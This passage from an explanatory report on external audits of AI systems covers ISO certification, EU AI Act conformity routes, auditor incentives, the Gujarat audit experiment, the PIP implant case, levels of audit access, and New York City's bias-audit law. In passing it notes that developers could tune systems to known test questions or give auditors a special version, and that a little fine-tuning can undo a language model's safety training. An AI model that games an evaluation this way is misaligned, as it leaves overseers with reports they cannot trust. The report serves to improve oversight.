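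The auditors could have done more. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to check that the client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities, so a demanding auditor might ask how the developer chose which groups to consider. If the product manager had copied the list from an older form, the auditor might have grounds for a finding. But the standard also requires auditors to check that the client has identified the necessary controls "based on the risk assessment", which the client writes.

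The auditors get another chance at the surveillance audits, when they review how the developer handles complaints. But rejected applicants usually complain to the employer, if they complain at all. Unless the employer passes those complaints on, the developer will have no record of them for the auditors to find.

The certificate in this example still has some value, because the developer has dated records that an investigator could use later and someone whose job is to deal with the problem once it comes to light. But a buyer who takes the certificate as evidence that the tool has no serious undiscovered harms has misunderstood what the auditors checked.

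### The EU AI Act's two routes

Product certification matters more under the EU AI Act, which requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. The Act, as adopted in 2024, has two procedures of its own: internal control (Annex VI), in which the provider assesses itself, and a procedure involving a notified body (Annex VII).

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to take part, although the authorities can ask to see the documentation later.

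Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the data that the provider used for training and testing. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. It can also get access to the model once it has tried every other reasonable way to check compliance. It issues a certificate if the system passes, approves later changes that could affect compliance, and audits the provider periodically. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty to test a product.

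The route depends on what the system is for. Most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, go through internal control. Only biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. Their providers can still choose internal control if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has recognised for this purpose. AI that is part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy, goes through the procedure in that law.

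| Type of high-risk system | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and most other listed uses | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, otherwise | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | Procedure in the product law | 2 August 2028 |

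The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for AI in products and for listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay is that the standards aren't finished, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that Europe's standards bodies now have time to publish them. A provider that follows a recognised standard will then benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on matters such as risk and quality management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

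According to the Act's preamble, most systems do not need a notified body because existing certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, so it made sense to limit their role at first. This concern is reasonable, since a bad outside assessment could give false comfort. But the result is odd, because a developer of hiring software that chooses to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lets outsiders examine its procedures, which the Act does not require.

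### Examining outcomes as well as process

Several proposals would have auditors examine how an AI system affects people as well as how the company manages it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a law or other framework. The auditor turns the law or framework into a public list of conditions, judges each one from evidence, and passes the system if it meets them all. The auditor then publishes the result for each condition, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit report stays confidential.

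Lam and colleagues prefer to have the company test the system and the auditor verify the tests, rather than have the auditor test the system directly. The auditor reads the company's evidence, asks for more if necessary and checks that it is true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that this is efficient and that an auditor who ran the tests herself would be less able to judge them impartially. They accept that direct testing may protect better against auditors who approve whatever they receive.

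Their criteria for hiring tools show how checks on process and outcome can inform each other. The criteria cover the results of the bias tests, who in the company is responsible for bias, and the company's risk assessment. Suppose the company writes in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the bias calculation, who would have no reason to ask about pages after seeing only the final figures. A calculation that treats the first and tenth pages alike could make the tool look fair when it isn't.

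The criteria require the company to identify "relevant risks related to bias", and the auditor decides which risks are relevant. This gives her more room to object to a missing risk than a checklist of groups would, but she still has to think of the risk herself. Lam and colleagues say that auditors currently learn to make such judgements largely on the job. They also warn that companies could study the criteria and prepare evidence to fit them, or look for a more lenient auditor. All of them work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, so their support for the method is weaker evidence than their criticisms of it.

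Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a broader framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The assessor interviews people involved with an AI system, from executives to those it affects, and collects its data, code and models. She then rates each stage of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For every topic, she rates the process and the outcome separately. In the final report, she gives the whole system one of four grades, and the lowest means she didn't get enough access to judge.

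That lowest grade is useful because the public would learn from it that a company had given auditors inadequate access, if the company agreed to publish it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors who lack access stop the audit, so the public may never hear that a company refused to show something.

The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had stopped using it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. Separately, they asked six specialists in auditing or governance for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

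The interviews uncovered problems that a review of the paperwork could easily have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people later on, but had no way to find out.

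These tests provide little evidence about the half of the framework that makes it distinctive. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they didn't test whether an assessor could judge outcomes. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing, and one user of the housing tool doubted that such people would understand the questions. The researchers had developed the rating scale partly from what they learned about the first system, so that system is a weak test of the scale. The framework can prompt staff to describe problems they already know about, but there is no evidence yet that it reveals harms nobody at the organisation has noticed.

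The framework also differs from certification in that the assessor recommends improvements and may return later to check on them. Two of the specialists wanted an ongoing partnership between assessors and developers. This would help a developer that wants to improve, but it comes close to combining advising and judging, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids. The recommendations come from a published scale, which reduces the problem because the assessor isn't inventing a solution for each client. Still, an assessor who has spent two years helping a developer move up the scale may find it hard to report that the developer hasn't moved up.

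The specialists were also concerned that companies have little reason to volunteer for third-party assurance, which may matter more than any detail of the method. One specialist could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

Some companies that sell AI agents try to reassure customers by combining two kinds of check, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for related matters such as privacy. The fuller version, Type II, covers how well the controls worked over a period of months. SOC 2 doesn't examine how an AI agent behaves. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, adds repeated technical tests for failures such as leaked data, harmful output and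 invented answers.

For a hiring agent, the SOC 2 report could show that the vendor protects applicants' personal data, and the AIUC-1 tests could show whether a cleverly worded CV can manipulate the agent. A buyer would learn more from the two together than from a review of procedures. But the tests follow a list of known failures, so they would show how the agent treats career gaps only if a tester thought to include that. The company behind AIUC-1 also works in insurance for AI agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests if claims cost it money. It also has a commercial interest in many companies adopting its standard.

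### Making assurance a profession

All these methods depend on the judgement of the people who use them, and there is no agreed training for the job. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) looked at whether AI assurance could become a profession like accountancy. They interviewed 15 people who worked in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The study is a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit.

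The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, but disagreed about which activities this involves. Those with a finance background wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined procedure with known consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

Groves and colleagues use yet another definition of "second-party": any assessor that has a contract with the company it assesses. By that definition, Schellman's certification of Workday was second-party work, although ISO/IEC 42006 describes certifying AI management systems as a third-party activity.

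Most interviewees thought that assurance needs technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. Hardly anyone has all of these in depth, so they favoured teams of specialists. ISO/IEC 42006 likewise allows much of the knowledge it requires to be spread across a team. Some interviewees also wanted social scientists on the team. A sociologist who knows how discrimination works in housing, for example, could help design a fairness test for software that allocates homes. One interviewee with a background in auditing said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Expert advisers can give engineers a reason to run tests they would not have thought of, which is a better argument for including them than a general appeal to diversity of views.

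The interviewees disagreed about standards. Some thought standards would make assurance more consistent and give assessors a clear idea of what to cover. Others had found that standards restrict the process and what it can find. Both views are plausible, as the example of career gaps shows.

The interviewees supported certifying individual assessors or accrediting their firms, but disagreed about who should do it. Some doubted that this would make assessors' methods consistent enough to be more effective. Groves and colleagues conclude that such schemes would not be a "silver bullet". They recommend separate certification tracks, so that someone who assesses AI in finance can show different skills from someone who works on social media. They also want general standards alongside standards for particular sectors and types of system.

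Regulation has been an important source of demand for assurance, but governments were moving towards deregulation when Groves and colleagues published their study in July 2025. The researchers therefore suggest that assessors explain how their work helps clients win customers and protect revenue. This approach may bring in business, but it gives assessors a reason to avoid awkward findings. The researchers propose professional norms and an ethical culture as a partial remedy.

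Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are. Most of the interviewees would benefit if their work became a recognised profession, which makes their doubts about certification more convincing. The study cites an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK already offer AI assurance goods or services, and that about 80 of them specialise in it. Customers have few agreed standards for telling careful assessors from careless ones.

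## What makes an outside audit reliable

A skilled outside auditor who follows a recognised standard can still write an unreliable report. Reliability also depends a lot on how the auditor earns money and what the client lets the auditor see.

### When honesty pays

In most audit markets, the client chooses the auditor and pays the bill. An auditor who reports that a hiring tool is unfair therefore risks losing a customer. A simple condition shows when even a purely self-interested auditor would report the problem:

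p × F > V

Here V is the value of the business the auditor would lose by giving an adverse report, p is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and F is what the auditor would lose if exposed.

Suppose an auditor makes $20,000 a year from the developer of a ranking tool and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An adverse report would lose the auditor that contract, and with it $100,000. If a false clean report came to light, the auditor would lose $1 million in fines and other clients. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. If nobody repeats audits, a false report might surface only through a lawsuit or a newspaper story. If the chance of that is 2%, lying costs the auditor $20,000 on average and saves $100,000.

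Random checks raise the expected cost of a false report. Suppose a regulator has a second auditor repeat one audit in five, and the repeat exposes three out of four false reports. The chance of exposure rises to about 17%, so lying costs about $170,000 on average. The regulator has to keep secret which audits it will repeat, because an auditor who knew could be honest in those and lenient in the rest.

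The regulator could instead raise the penalty. With a 2% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million, but a small audit firm can't lose more than it owns.

Another option is for someone other than the client to choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee, which brings V close to zero. Even then, the auditor could save money by skipping the tests and making up the results. If that saves $30,000 and the chance of exposure is still 2%, cheating remains profitable, so independent payment needs to be combined with checks on the auditor.

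### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this combination on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reported to the state regulator.

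The rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But the regulator thought the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, so an inaccurate report was very unlikely to be caught. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated $800, and some auditors had probably never taken the samples.

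The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

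The colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points too often, compared with about 5 points in the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

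About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

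The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because their owners expected the regulator to punish them if an auditor reported their pollution honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases in which a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases in which a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The two-year study may also have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding. The researchers estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

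### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and a regulator could assign them at random and pay them centrally. An auditor may need weeks to understand a complex AI system, so changing auditors every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Random checks are harder to copy because they depend on an agreed measure. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures. If an auditor's readings differed widely from the colleges' and always in the plant's favour, the auditor was almost certainly at fault.

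Many questions about AI have no such measure. Suppose a ranking tool puts 10% of men and 8% of women in the top tenth of the list. One auditor might report a gap of two percentage points and call it small, while another reports that women are 20% less likely than men to reach the top tenth and calls it serious. Both calculations are correct, so a regulator could hardly fine either auditor. Auditors could disagree even more about whether an impact assessment is adequate.

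Where there is an agreed calculation, an AI audit may be easier to recheck than a pollution audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors can query an AI system repeatedly, and that the results show how it would behave in practice. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second auditor can send the same thousand CVs to the same version of a ranking tool. The vendor would have to keep that version, since an update between the audits could explain any difference in the results.

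Random checks also don't uncover unknown harms. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured pollutants from a fixed list, so both would have missed a dangerous chemical that wasn't on it.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of their AI evaluation bodies the power to act on findings. More honest reports might therefore have little effect on AI systems.

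### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The implants carried the CE mark, and PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, as its notified body.

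TÜV Rheinland reviewed the implants' design file and audited PIP's quality system. By its own count it carried out thirteen audits, though none in 2005. Staff from a French sister company did most of this work. They checked raw materials by reading purchase orders and did not test the finished implants.

From 2002, PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). This was a strong clue, but an auditor had to compare the orders with production to see it. The auditors also found repeated faults in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate.

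The courts later said these signs called for an unannounced visit, but TÜV Rheinland never made one. The Paris appeal court had no doubt that such a visit would have uncovered the fraud, because PIP hid its orders for industrial gel only during audits.

The auditors' employer also had a commercial reason to be lenient. The French sister company had done business with PIP since 1997, and the two grew closer over time. It managed PIP's commercial relationship with TÜV Rheinland and set the certifier's fee.

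TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP ran a sophisticated fraud backed by extensive paperwork, and that the criminal courts found TÜV Rheinland to be one of the victims. The company says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test products. In court, it argued that matching gel purchases against production went beyond a routine audit, partly because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier. Auditors do usually sample records rather than reconstruct a company's accounts. But these auditors had access to the orders, so this is a weak excuse for missing a year in which PIP bought none of the approved filling.

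The civil courts took years to decide who was right. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable and awarded each claimant €3,000. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018, according to a ministerial answer published by France's National Assembly. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that German courts had meanwhile rejected similar claims, until one case reached the federal court, which asked the EU's top court for guidance.

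In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law.

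In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, and the Paris appeal court also held it liable that May. The Cour de cassation upheld the Paris court's finding that the certifier and its sister company had been negligent from September 2006 at the latest. The Cour de cassation also let women and distributors outside the EU claim compensation, because the CE mark had given them confidence too.

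The Cour de cassation sent one point about a single distributor to an appeal court in Lyon. The Paris judges had counted the negligence only from September 2006, although the gel purchases were a warning sign before then. In a companion case, an appeal court had found that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004, according to the Cour de cassation (2023).

PIP broke a promise about its materials and its customers suffered, which a better check of the company's claims would have prevented. AI auditors can also compare a developer's claims with its conduct. They could check whether the version of a ranking tool in the test report is the one customers use, or look in computing records for evidence that the developer ran the bias tests it describes. They could also query the tool through an ordinary customer's account without telling the developer, who might otherwise prepare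 a special version for the audit.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits to keep auditors honest. The court in Toulon awarded about 1,700 women €3,000 each, or roughly €5 million in total. That is a serious penalty, but the court imposed it more than ten years after PIP started using the wrong gel, and TÜV Rheinland was still contesting it a decade later. An auditor who wants to keep a client this year may not give much weight to a penalty that could take so long to arrive.

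### What different kinds of access reveal

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer gives them too little access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model itself. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

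An auditor can find real problems by querying a model, without knowing anything else about it. For example, the auditor might add a two-year gap to a CV and find that a ranking tool repeatedly places it lower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit.

Queries can prove that a failure exists, but a clean result means only that the auditor's questions didn't trigger one. Suppose a CV-screening tool penalises a career gap only if the applicant's last job was part-time. An auditor who starts with the CV of a full-time worker with no career gap and changes one detail at a time will never see the penalty. Just 20 yes-or-no details give over a million possible CVs, and real CVs contain more than that, so nobody can test every combination. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions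 and leave the underlying fault in place.

Documents and conversations with staff help auditors decide what to ask. Internal test reports show which groups the developer compared, so the auditor can spend time on the others. An engineer might mention that the team considered testing career gaps but ran out of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes giving auditors of the largest developers access to governance records, which could show whether managers knew about a problem and what they did. But documents can be wrong or incomplete, as PIP's were.

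Training data can show where a problem comes from. If recruiters in the past rejected most people with career gaps, a tool trained on their decisions will probably do the same. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets in which researchers found hateful material and child-abuse content. Many developers had used these datasets without noticing, which is good evidence that access to data can uncover harms the developers hadn't listed.

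Auditors with access to the model itself can search more systematically. They can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and try those instead of guessing. This works especially well for images. It is harder for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around this.

Auditors can also train a simple program, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If a probe can't predict from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be treating the two differently. An auditor could use a probe in the same way to check whether a ranking tool registers career gaps. The auditor would need to interpret the result carefully, since a model may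 register a gap without using it, and a weak probe may miss information that is there.

Auditors with this access can also train a model further to see whether dangerous abilities resurface. Several studies have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. This matters mainly for general-purpose models that customers can adapt or that someone might steal.

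| Access | What an auditor could learn about a ranking tool | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether adding a career gap lowers a CV's rank | The cause, and any penalty the auditor didn't test for |
| Documents and staff | Which groups the developer tested and which warnings it ignored | Whether the documents match the product |
| Training data | Whether past recruiters rejected people with gaps | How much the model learned from those decisions |
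| Model internals | Whether the model detects gaps and how they affect the score | How recruiters use the ranking |

Casper and colleagues make a strong case that more access allows auditors to run more kinds of test. They did not compare auditors with different access to the same system, so they can't say how many more problems greater access would reveal. Most of their evidence on model internals comes from attacks on image and language models. For a hiring tool, training data and a frank conversation with an engineer may be more useful than examining the model's internals. Several of the researchers also worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access.

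Developers have been slow to give outside auditors deeper access. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of leading models had mainly relied on querying the models. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products.

### An accurate report that misleads

An audit can mislead readers even when the auditor has good access and makes no mistakes, if the client asked a narrow question. For example, the developer of a ranking tool might hire an auditor to check only whether men and women in a sample of 2,000 applicants reach the top tenth of the list at equal rates.

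| Applicants | Number | In the top tenth | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with unbroken work histories | 750 | 90 | 12% |
| Women with career gaps | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Men with unbroken work histories | 950 | 98 | 10.3% |
| Men with career gaps | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Of the 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 100 of each reach the top tenth, so the auditor truthfully reports no difference between the sexes. But only 4% of people with career gaps reach the top tenth, compared with about 11% of everyone else. The auditor had the data to find this but wasn't hired to check for it.

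In an accord that the White House released in September 2026, large AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Workday's AI management system. Writing about the accord in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. She also points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, or what independence requires. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the criticism is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

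The simplest remedy is to publish the scope alongside the result. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors had. A useful report on the ranking tool would state that the auditor compared men and women, used one employer's data, did not examine career gaps, and asked for the training data but didn't get it. The last item is especially useful because a buyer then knows what to ask the vendor next.

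A client can choose a narrow scope even when the scope is published. A regulator could set a minimum scope, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope if new issues emerge. An auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract may hesitate to use that freedom.

### Objections and replies

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run tests through an interface that never gives them a copy. Auditors can first write their tests on a mock model with mock data. They can do the most sensitive work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

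These measures can't entirely remove the risk of leaks. Some outputs that look harmless may let a skilled user reconstruct part of the model, so developers will sometimes have good reason to refuse an auditor's request. Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over these refusals, which would work only if someone other than the developer decides. They also note that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may pass on more secrets than auditors would.

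Cost is a more serious objection for small vendors, as Desai acknowledges. A common fund could spread the cost. Suppose 100 vendors of hiring tools each need an audit that costs $40,000, and a regulator pays second auditors the same price to repeat 20 of them, chosen at random. The fund would need $4.8 million, or $48,000 per vendor, which is 20% more than without the repeat audits. If contributions depended on revenue, small vendors would pay less.

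The Gujarat study shows that paying auditors from a central fund can work. But the researchers raised the money themselves, so the study doesn't show that an industry would agree to finance such a fund. Whoever ran a permanent fund would also have power over the auditors, and vendors would have a reason to lobby for cheap, quick audits.

Buyers could pay for audits instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake, as the payment condition predicts. But a buyer who pays for an audit of a ranking tool can't easily stop other buyers from using the result for free, so each buyer has a reason to wait for another to pay.

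*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for clients to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. These rules are easier to introduce than a common fund, but an auditor who follows all of them still loses money by upsetting a client.

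A shortage of auditors would limit any scheme based on random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, which was more capacity than the researchers needed. If only three firms can examine a certain kind of AI system, they will keep checking one another's work, and each will have a reason to go easy on the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accrediting auditors, letting specialist firms work together and setting up an oversight body modelled on the US board that supervises financial auditors. A regulator could also have its own staff do the random checks, at least for simple calculations.

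The lack of agreed measures is the hardest problem, because neither money nor access solves it. Regulators can start with the parts of an audit that a second person can repeat. For example, they could specify how to calculate the difference in a system's results for men and women, and penalise auditors who get it badly wrong. On questions of judgement, such as whether the developer considered the right groups, auditors could publish their reasons so that others can challenge them. Auditors may then concentrate on what the regulator can check and neglect the rest.

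Uninvited researchers can make up for some of this neglect, since they choose their own questions. They also make it riskier for an auditor to write a false clean report, because any of them might expose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a "safe harbour", a rule that protects people from legal threats if they test AI systems in good faith and follow established good practice. It also recommends keeping the protection narrow enough that careless testers remain liable for harm they cause. Such a rule would let researchers send made-up CVs to a ranking tool without fear of a lawsuit, but it wouldn't give them access to the training data or the records of real applicants.

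## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

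### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that use statistical or AI methods to produce a simple result, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The law applies only if the employer relies on that result alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

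Suppose an employer judges applicants by a software ranking, a work sample and years of experience. The law applies if the ranking counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, because the ranking then doesn't outweigh the others. Two employers can therefore use the same tool when only one needs an audit. Recruiters also may not follow the official weights. If they open only the applications at the top of the list, they reject everyone else on the ranking alone, but an outsider would have trouble finding that out.

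*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally wanted a narrower law. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the definition's test of how much a tool assists a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the test.

According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit requirement covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not searching a CV database for people to invite to apply. The employer is responsible for making sure the audit happens, even if a vendor built the tool. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to share.

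### Audit, publication and notice

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, so nobody vets them the way accreditation bodies vet certifiers.

The auditor normally works with data from the tool's past use. Several employers can pool their data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from. Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' sex or race.

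Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

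The city's penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023). Violations can add up daily, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They also point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, job posting or applicant. Publishing an audit that shows severe bias does not violate Local Law 144, although the employer may have broken other laws against discrimination.

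### What the impact ratio measures

For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

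The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, with 2,571 applicants, women have a ratio of 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. Of the 14 combined groups, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

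Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they could omit the only low ratio in the city's example. They must still publish the group's size and selection rate. The exemption is sensible because ratios for tiny groups are unreliable, but it mostly removes ratios for Indigenous applicants. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exemption.

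The law doesn't require calculations for age, disability, pregnancy or gaps in work history. A tool that selects men and women at equal rates but ranks people with career gaps lower would have an impact ratio of 1.00 for sex.

The ratio also can't show why groups fare differently. One group's applicants may be better qualified, or the tool may be biased. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) suggests separating these explanations by changing only the names, pronouns and similar details in real applications and comparing the scores. Local Law 144 doesn't require this test.

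The ratio also doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, note that a model's results may show who received a high ranking but not who got the job. Their company sells broader audits, but the point is sound, since a fair ranking does little for women if the managers who interview them are biased.

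### The measure for tools that give scores

Many tools give every applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio then compares those shares. This works well if employers take the top half of applicants, but most vacancies attract so many people that employers take a much smaller share.

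Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| In the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The published audit would contain only the first ratio.

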